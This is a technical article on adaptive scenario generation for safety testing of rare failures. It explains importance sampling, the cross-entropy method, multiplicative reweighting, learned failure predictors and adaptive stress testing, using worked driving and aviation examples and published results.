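# Adaptive scenario generation for safety testing: shifting tests towards failures, convergence and bias

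## Rare failures and why tests are reweighted

Adaptive scenario generation tests the safety of trained systems whose serious failures are rare. The tester runs the system under a batch of test conditions, sees where it did badly, and draws the next batch from conditions closer to the ones that caused trouble. Researchers have applied this method to driving software and aircraft collision avoidance, and more recently to language models. It can find failures far sooner than random testing, but it also inflates the failure count because the tester deliberately chooses conditions where failure is more likely. The tester has to correct for this before using the count to support any claim about safety in ordinary use.

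A *policy* is the fixed decision rule or AI system under test, such as the software that steers a car or a language model that answers prompts. A *scenario* is one set of test conditions, such as the weather, the behaviour of other drivers, or a prompt. The *nominal distribution* describes how often each scenario occurs in the use that the safety claim covers. The *failure probability*, written p, is the chance that the policy fails on a scenario drawn from the nominal distribution.

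The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. In an aviation example from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), a collision-avoidance system fails if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The nominal distribution matters just as much, because the same driving software can have quite different failure probabilities in a desert city and a city with snow.

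The same scenario can end differently on different runs. A car may get through a wet junction nine times and crash on the tenth because of sensor noise or a pedestrian's timing. Each scenario x therefore has a chance of failure, f(x), and the overall failure probability p is the average of f(x) over the nominal distribution.

Take an invented driving policy that meets only three kinds of conditions.

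| Scenario | Nominal probability | Chance of failure | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 0.989 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.010 | 10% | 0.0010 |
| Glare | 0.001 | 50% | 0.0005 |

The contributions add up to p = 0.0015, or about one failure in 667 drives. Glare is much more dangerous than rain, but it is so rare that it causes only one third of all failures, while rain causes the other two thirds.

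### What random testing costs

In random testing the tester draws n scenarios from the nominal distribution, runs the policy on each, and divides the number of failures by n. The answer is right on average. The trouble is noise. Each test scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent scores has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

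relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however many tests that takes. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule of thumb that a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ needs 10ʳ⁺² random tests for a 10% error. The invented driver needs about 66,600 tests, about 65,800 of which are normal driving, where failures never occur.

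Often the tester doesn't need an estimate of p, only some assurance that it is below a limit ε. This takes fewer tests, but *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) still puts the minimum at about 1/ε. A policy that fails at exactly the rate ε passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nε). That is 37% after 1/ε tests, 14% after 2/ε and 5% after 3/ε. So the usual 95% confidence takes about 3/ε tests, all without a failure.

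The number of tests needed depends heavily on the statistical bound. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0015, the exact calculation requires about 2,000 tests without a failure. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that Corso and colleagues quote for the same situation, requires about 820,000.

How small ε has to be depends on how much harm a failure does. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company should not deploy a car that fails more than once in 100 million miles, and it would have to drive at least that far in random tests to find out whether a car meets that limit.

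Fatal crashes are rare in real driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs about 96 deaths.

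Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, has since come close to the smaller of those distances, with 271.3 million miles reported without a human driver through June 2026. That is enough to measure common outcomes, and the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, because the published comparison pools fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury, and the RAND figure assumes a record with no deaths. The results also apply only to the nominal distribution they came from, and the cities where Waymo operates get no appreciable snow.

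Simulators make each test cheaper, but they don't reduce the number of tests needed to find a rare failure. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling. The median robot fell once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need over 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than the training used. The team also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed during the evaluation, so those 36 could not be ranked.

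Language models now pose the same problem. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) is about models that get between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand questions wrong. At such low error rates, tight confidence limits require a prohibitive number of random tests. These rates matter because rare events can come to dominate the risk as AI agents act for longer without human oversight (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

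### Finding a failure and estimating p

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability p. An engineer repairing a policy needs an example of it failing, while a regulator deciding whether to allow it on the road needs p.

The tasks need different tests. In the example, the quickest way to see a failure is to test only in glare, which takes two runs on average, compared with 667 for random testing. Uesato and colleagues state the general rule that the fastest search repeatedly runs the policy on whichever scenario has the highest f(x). The most likely failure, however, is a crash in rain, because ordinary use produces two of those for each crash in glare. Estimating p requires tests in both rain and glare.

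The same team's experiments show how much the tasks differ in practice. They used the humanoid and a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall. Nobody knew f(x) for either, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict it, using data from earlier, weaker versions of each policy, which failed more often. They then drew a large set of random starting conditions (1,000 for the car, 10,000 for the humanoid), ran the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. The median number of runs needed to find a failure fell from about 1,000 to 5 for the car and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. The researchers report median reductions of 198-fold and 3,100-fold.

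The savings were much smaller when the goal was to estimate p. Getting within a factor of three of the true value with 95% confidence took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues report these as 14-fold and 34-fold reductions.

A search can stop at the first failure of any kind, but an estimate needs *coverage*, which means that the tests give enough probability to every *failure mode*, or group of scenarios that cause failure in the same way. Missing a mode doesn't matter to a search that has already found a failure, but it leaves that mode's share of p out of the estimate. Both sets of savings also depend on the earlier versions having failed in ways related to how the final one fails. The researchers accept that their approach is not enough where the final policy's failures look nothing like the old ones.

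### The importance-sampling identity

Suppose the tester draws scenarios from a *proposal distribution* of their own choosing, which gives scenario x the probability Q(x) where the nominal distribution gives it P(x). Then:

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

p = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The second line is the first multiplied and divided by Q(x). This makes it an average over the proposal, so the tester can estimate it from tests drawn from it. Each safe run still scores 0, but each failure now scores P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, and the mean of the scores estimates p. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is called the *importance weight*, and the procedure is called *importance sampling*.

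The identity holds as long as Q(x) is above zero wherever the policy can fail in ordinary use. A proposal that left out rain would break this condition and make the estimate too low. Any proposal that meets it gives the right answer on average. The weights do not depend on f(x), so a wrong guess about where the policy fails makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. They do depend on P(x), so an error in P(x) can bias the estimate. If rain made up 2% of driving instead of the assumed 1%, with normal driving making up the difference, the true p would be 0.0025, and running more tests with the old weights would not reveal the error.

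If the tester of the invented driver skips normal driving and draws rain two thirds of the time and glare one third, then 900 tests include 600 in rain, with about 60 failures, and 300 in glare, with about 150. The raw failure rate is 210 out of 900, or 23%, which is about 156 times p. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA presentation, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn that when testers speed up the arrival of failures, the resulting probabilities may be misleading.

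The raw count distorts the relative frequency of each cause of failure as well as the total. Glare accounts for 150 of the 210 failures, so an engineer reading the log would probably fix the glare failures first, even though rain causes twice as many failures as glare on the road.

The weights correct both the estimate of p and rain's share of it. Each rain test has weight 0.01 ÷ (2/3) = 0.015, and each glare test has weight 0.001 ÷ (1/3) = 0.003. The 60 rain failures then contribute 0.90 and the 150 glare failures 0.45, for a total of 1.35. Dividing by the 900 tests gives 0.0015, which equals p, and rain again accounts for two thirds of it.

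What the tester gains is precision. The variance of one weighted score is

Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) − p²

and for this proposal it comes to 0.00001425, against 0.001498 for a random test. That is a 105-fold reduction. A relative error of 10%, which took about 66,600 random tests, now takes about 630.

### The proposal that would leave no noise

The split of two thirds and one third comes from how often rain and glare occur among the drives that end in failure. The nominal distribution restricted to cases that end in failure is called the *failure-conditional distribution*, and it is important in the theory.

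If the scenario fully determined the outcome, f(x) would always be 0 or 1. Corso and colleagues work in this setting, where the failure-conditional distribution gives each failing scenario the probability P(x)/p and every other scenario zero. Every test drawn from it fails and has weight P(x) ÷ (P(x)/p), which is p. A single test would give the failure probability exactly, so this is called the *zero-variance distribution*. But to build it, the tester must already know which scenarios fail and must divide by p, the number the tests were meant to find. Many adaptive methods try to approach this distribution from one round of tests to the next.

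In the driving example, the tester cannot reach the target because weather alone does not determine the outcome. The tester can choose rain but cannot choose the one drive in ten that ends in a crash. About 77% of the tests still end safely and score zero, and the failures carry two different weights, so the estimate is still noisy.

The two-thirds split can be improved slightly. Uesato and colleagues prove that when outcomes stay random, the proposal with the least variance is proportional to P(x)√f(x). For rain this is 0.01 × √0.1 = 0.00316, and for glare 0.001 × √0.5 = 0.00071, so the best split is about 82% rain and 18% glare. Rain needs more tests because each rain failure carries five times the weight of a glare failure under the old split, so one more or fewer changes the estimate considerably. The new split reduces the variance about 118-fold compared with random testing, instead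 of 105-fold, and a 10% error takes about 565 tests instead of 630.

Drawing from this proposal is simple once a prediction of f(x) exists. Uesato and colleagues draw a random scenario from the nominal distribution, keep it with probability √f(x), and run the policy only on the scenarios they keep. In the example, the tester would discard about 257 scenarios for each one kept. This is worthwhile when drawing a scenario takes almost no effort and running the policy takes a lot, as in their experiments.

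The share of tests that fail is thus a poor guide to how good an estimate is. It is 50% when the tester draws only glare, 23% under the two-thirds split, and 17% under the split that estimates p best. All these splits are based on the column of failure chances, which the tester of a real policy doesn't have at the start and must learn from the tests.

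## Four ways to shift tests towards failures

A tester who doesn't know where the policy fails has to start from a guess and improve it with test results. The four methods below differ in how they do this and in what the tester must provide in advance.

| Method | What the tester supplies | What the method learns | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | A score for how close each run came to failure | The settings of a proposal distribution | A proposal and, after weighting, an estimate of p |
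| Multiplicative reweighting | A list of scenario classes and a loss for each run | One weight per class | The class with the highest average loss |
| Learned failure predictor | Results from related policies | A model that predicts f(x) | A quick search for failures, or an estimate of p |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator that runs step by step | An adversary that chooses disturbances | Likely paths to failure |

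### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* refits the proposal in each round to the scenarios that came closest to failure. It needs a score that grades safe runs as well as failed ones, such as the smallest gap between two cars. The tester also picks a family of proposal distributions with adjustable settings, for example all normal distributions with a given spread. Each round then has four steps:

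1. Draw N scenarios from the current proposal, run the policy on each, and sort the runs by score.
2. Set a temporary *performance level* that only the top-scoring share ρ of the runs reach. If more than that share have already failed, use actual failure as the level.
3. Give each run that reaches the level its importance weight, and find the settings that best fit the weighted runs.
4. Move the current settings some or all of the way towards the fitted ones.

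Step 3 picks the settings that maximise the sum of w ln Q(x) over the top runs, where w is a run's importance weight. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) gives this formula. For normal distributions with a fixed spread, the solution is the weighted average of the top scenarios. Once the level has reached failure, the fit approximates the member of the family closest to the failure-conditional distribution in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

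Suppose a landing policy fails whenever a gust reaches strength 4, on a scale where gusts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The failure probability is about 32 in a million. Let ρ be 10%, keep the spread of the proposal at 1, and take full steps. If the rounds are large enough for noise not to matter, the method proceeds like this:

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Performance level | Mean after refitting |
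|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

The first round contains hardly any failures, but its strongest gusts indicate which way to shift the next round. After three rounds, 59% of the gusts drawn make the policy fail. Estimating p with a 10% error takes about 450 weighted tests from this proposal, compared with 3.2 million random tests.

The weights in step 3 keep the proposal from overshooting. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) gives a version without them, which takes the plain average of the top runs. That version suits a search for the worst case, but in the gust example it would keep raising the mean past 4, even though most real failures come from gusts only a little above 4.

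Real rounds are small, so the fit is noisy. *CEoptim* (2015), which describes a software package for the method, puts the usual value of ρ between 0.01 and 0.1. With 1,000 runs and ρ = 0.01, ten runs decide where the proposal goes next. Step 4 can dampen this noise by *smoothing*:

new settings = (1 − a) × old settings + a × fitted settings

The step size a lies between 0 and 1, and the tester can set it separately for the mean and the spread. It also affects whether the proposals converge, a question studied in the theory of stochastic approximation. Another remedy is to use more of the data. The improved method in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) replaces the sharp cutoff at the performance level with a smooth curve, so every run has some influence on the fit.

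### Cross-entropy on a simulated motorway

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the cross-entropy method to test self-driving software. The software drove one of six cars along about two kilometres of a simulated Interstate 80 in California. A neural network trained to imitate drivers in real traffic videos controlled the other five. Each scenario set the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and determined how the other five drove by setting the 404 numbers in the network's last layer. The score was the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run counted as dangerous if that time fell below a threshold.

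The first policy relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor. The team ran 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations with ρ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.8. Depending on the threshold, the resulting proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as random testing and reduced the variance of the estimate 2- to 16-fold. For a second policy, which steered using camera images, 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations gave a proposal that produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random testing. Overall, the team reports a 2- to 20-fold gain over random testing. Because the simulator also runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, they report that testing is faster than road testing by a factor of 10 to 300 times the number of processors.

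These ratios count only the runs made after the proposal was final. Learning the proposal for the lidar policy took 500,000 simulations. At the strictest threshold, another 100,000 gave an estimate of 19.8 dangerous runs per million, with a standard error of 8.9. Random testing would reach the same standard error in roughly 160,000 to 250,000 runs, so for this one estimate the adaptive method needed more simulations than random testing. The camera policy needed only 20,000 simulations for learning. At the strictest threshold, the adaptive method used 70,000 runs, including those for learning, to match the precision of about 180,000 or more random runs.

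The weighted estimates in the camera results may be too low. They were lower than the estimates from random testing at all four thresholds in the published comparison. The largest gap was 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 against 43, about 2.5 standard errors. The four comparisons are not independent, because a run below one threshold is also below every looser one. But a proposal that rarely samples some of the failures usually gives an estimate that is too low, and the learned proposal was narrow, with starting conditions that had half the variance of the nominal ones.

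The choice of score affected which failures the method found. The learned proposal boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, which O'Kelly and colleagues attribute to measuring time to collision from the centre of the car. This gives a sideswipe a lower value than a crash at the front or rear. A different measurement would have produced a different list of failures for the same driving software.

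The team also had to restrict the search. They let the average of each of the 404 network values move by at most 0.01, partly to keep the other drivers realistic and partly because importance weights become numerically unstable with so many dimensions.

The method itself has two further weaknesses. First, if the only result is pass or fail, it cannot use near misses to move towards failures, and the first rounds usually contain no failures to fit the proposal to. Second, the family of proposals may be too limited. A single normal distribution, for example, cannot concentrate on strong gusts from the left and from the right at once. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) points out that a poor family, or settings that have not converged, can make the estimate too low in a way the tester cannot detect.

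### Multiplicative reweighting

Sometimes the tester already has a list of scenario classes, such as kinds of weather or categories of prompt, and only has to decide how to divide the tests among them. *Multiplicative reweighting* keeps one weight for each class and draws classes in proportion to their weights. After each round it updates them by the rule

new weight of class b ∝ old weight of class b × exp(a × L_b)

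where L_b is the average loss in class b and a is the step size. The tester then rescales the weights to add up to one. The loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or it can be a graded measure of harm.

The rule is common in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses it to make a network learn more from the groups of examples on which it does worst. The paper contrasts it with an older algorithm that picks the single worst group at each step, and finds the gradual update important for stability. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same kind of update to groups of prompts for a language model. In training, the loss of a hard group falls as the model improves, so the weight can move to other groups, but a policy under test doesn't change, so the rule favours the same class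 every round.

The invented driver from the previous section shows the effect. We start from the nominal distribution, set a = 1, and use the true failure chances as the losses (0 in normal driving, 10% in rain and 50% in glare). The last column compares the variance of the weighted estimate of p with the variance under random testing.

| Rounds | Normal driving | Rain | Glare | Variance relative to random testing |
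|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 84.9% | 2.3% | 12.7% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.03% | 0.006% | 99.96% | 109 |

At first the rule improves the estimate. By round 20 it selects almost no tests in rain, which causes two thirds of all failures, and the estimate is noisier than under random testing. The estimate is still right on average, but only because a failure in rain, now rarely sampled, gets a very large weight. A tester who stops before seeing one gets an estimate that is too low.

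A penalty for leaving the nominal distribution prevents the collapse. The tester now looks for the class weights that maximise the average loss minus τ times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal distribution. The best weights have a simple form:

weight of class b ∝ nominal probability of class b × exp(L_b/τ)

To reach them step by step, the tester changes the update to

new weight ∝ (old weight)^(1 − aτ) × (nominal probability)^(aτ) × exp(a × L_b)

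The middle factor pulls each class back towards its nominal share. The larger τ is, the closer the tests stay to ordinary use and the less they can concentrate on the worst class.

Stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. With fixed losses and a nominal start, n rounds of the plain rule give exactly the weights that are best for τ = 1/(an), so the row for round 10 also gives the best weights for τ = 0.1. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* similarly leaves an explicit penalty term out of its training code because the exponential update already supplies one.

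No value of τ makes this a good method for estimating p. Even the best value reduces the variance of the estimate for the invented driver less than fourfold, while a proposal proportional to P(x)√f(x) reduces it 118-fold. Normal driving is so common that it keeps most of the weight until the exponentials are very large, and by then glare has more weight than rain. The rule is good at finding the class with the highest failure chance, but this depends on the list of classes, since a bend that is dangerous only in rain is hidden by the average for rain.

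Noise is also a problem when each test covers only one class, because the tester then has to divide the observed loss by the probability of drawing that class. Without this correction, a class would gain weight simply by being tested more often.

In a related approach, *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) counts how often each value of a scenario parameter does and does not lead to a failure. Before each test, it draws a failure probability for every value at random from a distribution based on that value's counts, then tests the value with the highest draw. Values with few tests have wide distributions, so they still have a chance of being selected. The program also learns which simulator features it can switch off without changing the result. In a driving simulator, the two methods together reduced the average time to find a failure 18-fold. This result doesn't show how much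 of the gain came from better scenarios and how much from faster simulation, and the counts do not estimate p.

### A learned failure predictor

Uesato and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method for their humanoid robot because a run either ended in a fall or didn't, and even a test as long as the whole training would have produced only about three falls. With so few falls to learn from, they trained the network that predicts f(x) on runs of earlier, weaker versions of the robot. The network's inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure had added to the robot's actions.

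Such a predictor can be useful even if it badly misjudges the overall level of risk. Suppose the chance of failure is the scenario's difficulty multiplied by the version's weakness. Weak versions fail often, so they provide plenty of data about difficulty. The final version's weakness is hard to measure, but it multiplies every prediction by the same number, so an error in it changes neither the ranking of scenarios nor the proposal.

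The best proposal minimises the variance of a weighted score, which depends on Q only through the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x). At the minimum, moving a little probability from one scenario to another must leave this sum unchanged. That happens only if P(x)²f(x)/Q(x)² is the same for every scenario, so Q(x) must be proportional to P(x)√f(x).

Rejection sampling, which draws a nominal scenario and keeps it with probability √f(x), is simple and doesn't require the tester to calculate P(x), which may be impossible for something as complicated as a robot's pose. Each scenario kept has the importance weight Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f over the nominal distribution. The tester can estimate Z from a huge number of draws because this requires running only the predictor, not the policy. For the invented driver, Z is 0.00387, which gives a rain test the weight 0.0122 and a glare test 0.0055.

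Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than one half. A larger exponent may work better if the predictor overestimates the risk, and a smaller one if it underestimates the risk.

The 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings in the search leave out the time needed to train the predictor. With training included, the median time to the first failure fell from 2.7 hours to about 6 minutes for the car (27-fold) and from 77 hours to about 76 minutes for the humanoid (61-fold). To check the estimates of p, the team measured the true values with 5 million random runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid.

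The predictor also helped in choosing among the 50 humanoid versions. Random testing could not rank most of them, but tests guided by the predictor quickly exposed the weak ones. The version selected using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

An easier method is to replay every scenario that caused a failure in training, starting with the most recent. For the median humanoid, this took about 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random testing but about 300 times as many as the predictor. It found no failures for one of the five humanoids. The racing cars had fewer than 20 old failures that could occur under the nominal distribution, and none of them caused a crash when replayed. A policy can learn to handle the specific scenarios it once failed and still fail on similar ones. Regression tests built from past incidents have the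 same weakness.

The main danger is a scenario that the predictor wrongly rates as low-risk. The tester will seldom run it, and when it does cause a failure, that failure gets a large weight. Most estimates will then be too low and a few far too high. Uesato and colleagues give two reasons to expect fewer such errors in their case. Weaker versions fail more often, so a predictor trained on them tends to overestimate risk. For the humanoid, they also used a network that compares each new scenario with stored examples and gives a higher risk to unfamiliar ones. They also suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone.

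### Updating the predictor during the tests

When there are no earlier versions, the tester has to train the predictor on a stand-in policy, which may fail in other ways. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a predictor and corrects it as results arrive. With probability ε, its program tests a scenario drawn from the nominal distribution. Otherwise, it draws scenarios until the predictor gives one a failure chance above a threshold, and tests that one. This is a *defensive mixture*, a proposal that keeps a fixed share of nominal draws. It can reach every failure that occurs in ordinary use, and no importance weight can exceed 1/ε.

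When tests are plentiful, the program retrains the predictor after every 5,000. The team tried this on three simulated tasks, with 150,000 tests each. In one of them, three predators have to catch a prey before time runs out, and a failure means that the prey escapes. The starting predictor flagged 56% of the failures, but only 6% of the scenarios it flagged really ended in failure. The results after 150,000 tests depended on ε:

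| Share of nominal draws (ε) | Flagged scenarios that fail | Failures that the predictor flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 10% |
| 5% | 32% | 14% |
| 20% | 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 15% | 42% |

Retraining made the predictor more accurate about the scenarios it flagged, but it missed more of the other failures. Without any nominal draws, the program no longer tested where 90% of the failures lay, so no result could correct the mistake. In a second task, with a walking robot, the predictor eventually got worse with more tests when ε = 0. Its average precision, which combines both columns across all thresholds, rose to 0.233 after 25,000 tests and then fell to 0.201 after 150,000. With ε = 20%, it ended at 0.267.

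When tests are scarce, the program mixes three ready-made predictors and adjusts mainly their shares in the mixture. It applies importance weights to the results because the tests no longer follow the nominal distribution. In the experiments, one of the three predictors came from the policy under test, so its correct share was 100%. It received between 92% and 100% with the weights, and between 45% and 59% without them. After 10,000 tests, the mixture also outperformed retraining in all three tasks. This set-up was favourable, however, because a tester with a new policy will rarely have a predictor that already fits it.

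Yang and colleagues measure how well their tests find and predict failures, but they don't estimate p. That would be harder because the weights vary so widely. Suppose the predictor flags 1% of nominal scenarios and ε is 5%. A failure in a flagged scenario then has weight 0.0105, while one in an unflagged scenario has weight 20. One unflagged failure counts as much as 1,900 flagged ones, so the estimate jumps whenever the predictor misses a failure.

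### Adaptive stress testing

Many failures build up during a run from a series of gusts, pilot actions or sensor errors that would each be harmless alone. *Adaptive stress testing* chooses these disturbances one step at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Here, the program is the adversary of the policy under test. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the adversary picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the policy reacts. The simulator then returns how likely the disturbance was and whether the policy has failed.

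Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, give the standard reward:

- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance;
- at the end of a run without a failure, minus the smallest distance to failure during the run;
- on reaching a failure, a fixed reward, which according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) is usually zero.

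The probabilities of successive disturbances multiply, so their logarithms add up. Among the runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most likely. The distance term guides the adversary until it finds a failure. This term must also be large enough compared with the logarithms, or the adversary will score higher with a calm run without a failure.

Lipkis and Agogino's example is an aircraft that drifts towards a runway for ten time steps and fails if it lands more than 1 unit from the centre line. At each step, a gust moves it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the aircraft starts on the centre line, a single gust of size 1 would cause a failure, but it lowers the log-probability of the run by 556 compared with no gusts. Ten gusts of size 0.1 in the same direction move the aircraft just as far and lower the log-probability by only 56. The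 reward is therefore higher for a steady push to one side, which a tester looking only for extreme gusts would miss.

Researchers have used the method in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions and tells them how to manoeuvre. Where the researchers could not observe the simulator's internal state, the adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The tests found several kinds of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. The researchers also searched for situations in which ACAS X did worse than TCAS, the system it was due to replace, and the results became part of the certification case. Lipkis and Agogino trained an adversary that caused a failure in 97% of runs on a version of ACAS X for small drones.

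Neither that 97% nor the likelihood of the best path measures how often the drones would come too close in ordinary use. When disturbances vary continuously, the simulator gives each path a probability density, which depends on the units. Measuring ten gusts in feet instead of metres divides the density of the path by about 144,000, while the risk stays the same. To get a probability, the tester has to add up all the similar paths that also end in failure, and the search does not measure how many there are. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake these tiny densities for evidence of exceptionally low risk. With enough training, the best paths are all small variations of one another, so a long list of them may describe a single failure mode.

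### Adding a probability by resampling

Lipkis and Agogino estimate the failure probability p by using the trained adversary to build a proposal distribution. They first train the adversary to output the most dangerous of the likely disturbances for any position of the aircraft. Then they run the simulation many more times, drawing the gust at each step from the nominal distribution with probability ε = 5%, and otherwise from a copy of that distribution centred on the adversary's output. Each run's importance weight is the product of the weights at its ten steps, and the estimate of p is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

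The true failure probability for the runway can be calculated, and it is 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. Random testing would need about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with a standard deviation of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³, or 42% of the estimate. Despite that spread, getting the order of magnitude right for such a rare event is impressive.

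Even that error bar is probably too small. The aircraft's starting position is also random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the procedure draws it from the unshifted nominal distribution. The numbers in the example imply that about 70% of the failure probability comes from approaches that start more than five standard deviations from the centre line. Ten million draws contain about six of those. The estimate and its calculated standard deviation therefore both depend heavily on a handful of runs. It would help to shift the starting position in the same way the procedure shifts the gusts.

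Long runs are also difficult because the weights from each step multiply. With ε = 5%, the weight at any one step cannot exceed 20, but over ten steps the product can reach 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. If the sampler chose once per run, instead of at every step, whether to use the nominal distribution, the weight for the whole run could not exceed 20. Lipkis and Agogino report that the estimates tend to get worse as runs get longer.

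They also found that a partly trained adversary consistently gives estimates that are too low, so the tester has to check that training has converged before relying on the result. In later work they use the adversary as the starting point for Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method makes small random changes to known failures, which lets it sample from the failure-conditional distribution without importance weights.

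## Writing the update as stochastic approximation

The smoothing step of the cross-entropy method can also take this form:

new settings = old settings + a × (fitted settings − old settings)

Each update moves the proposal's settings a partial step in a direction computed from noisy test results. Multiplicative reweighting works similarly but uses a different direction. Statisticians have studied such rules since 1951 under the name *stochastic approximation*, which means finding the root of a function by making small, repeated corrections based on noisy measurements. Their theory helps a tester predict where an update rule will take the proposal.

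### The original problem

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, imagine an experimenter who sets a level x and gets a noisy response. The average response rises with x, but the experimenter doesn't know how, and wants to find the level at which the average response equals a given target. One of their examples uses only yes-or-no responses, as when a biologist looks for the dose that affects a given share of animals.

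The same example fits a safety test. Suppose a landing policy's chance of failure f(x) rises gradually with gust strength x, and the tester wants the strength at which it fails 10% of the time. The rule is

x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(0.1 − y_n)

where y_n is 1 if the policy failed in test n and 0 if it landed safely. A safe landing raises the next gust by 0.1a_n, and a failure lowers it by 0.9a_n. At the strength where one run in ten fails, nine small increases cancel one large decrease. In weaker gusts the increases win, and in stronger gusts the decreases win. Robbins and Monro proved that with step sizes such as 1/n, the level converges to the right value from any starting point. The tester doesn't need a formula for f(x).

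The same trick can set the performance level in the cross-entropy method. *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees* (Joseph and Bhatnagar, 2018) raises the level by (1 − ρ)a when a run reaches it and lowers it by ρa otherwise. The level settles where a share ρ of the runs reach it, so the tester can update it after every run without sorting a batch.

The general form of all these rules is

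θ_{n+1} = θ_n + a_n[h(θ_n) + M_{n+1}]

Here θ is what the tester adjusts, such as a gust strength, the mean of a proposal or a list of class weights. The *drift* h(θ) is the average direction of the update, and M_{n+1} is the noise, the actual direction minus the average one. In the gust example the drift is 0.1 − f(x_n), and the noise is f(x_n) − y_n.

The noise must average zero given everything that happened before the test, but it doesn't have to be independent from one test to the next. This matters for adaptive testing because earlier results determine the proposal for the next scenario.

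### The differential-equation method

Without the noise, the update would be Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. For the equation dθ/dt = h(θ), it repeatedly moves θ by a short time step multiplied by h(θ). The *differential-equation method*, which *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) credits to Ljung, treats an adaptive procedure as a noisy version of this calculation.

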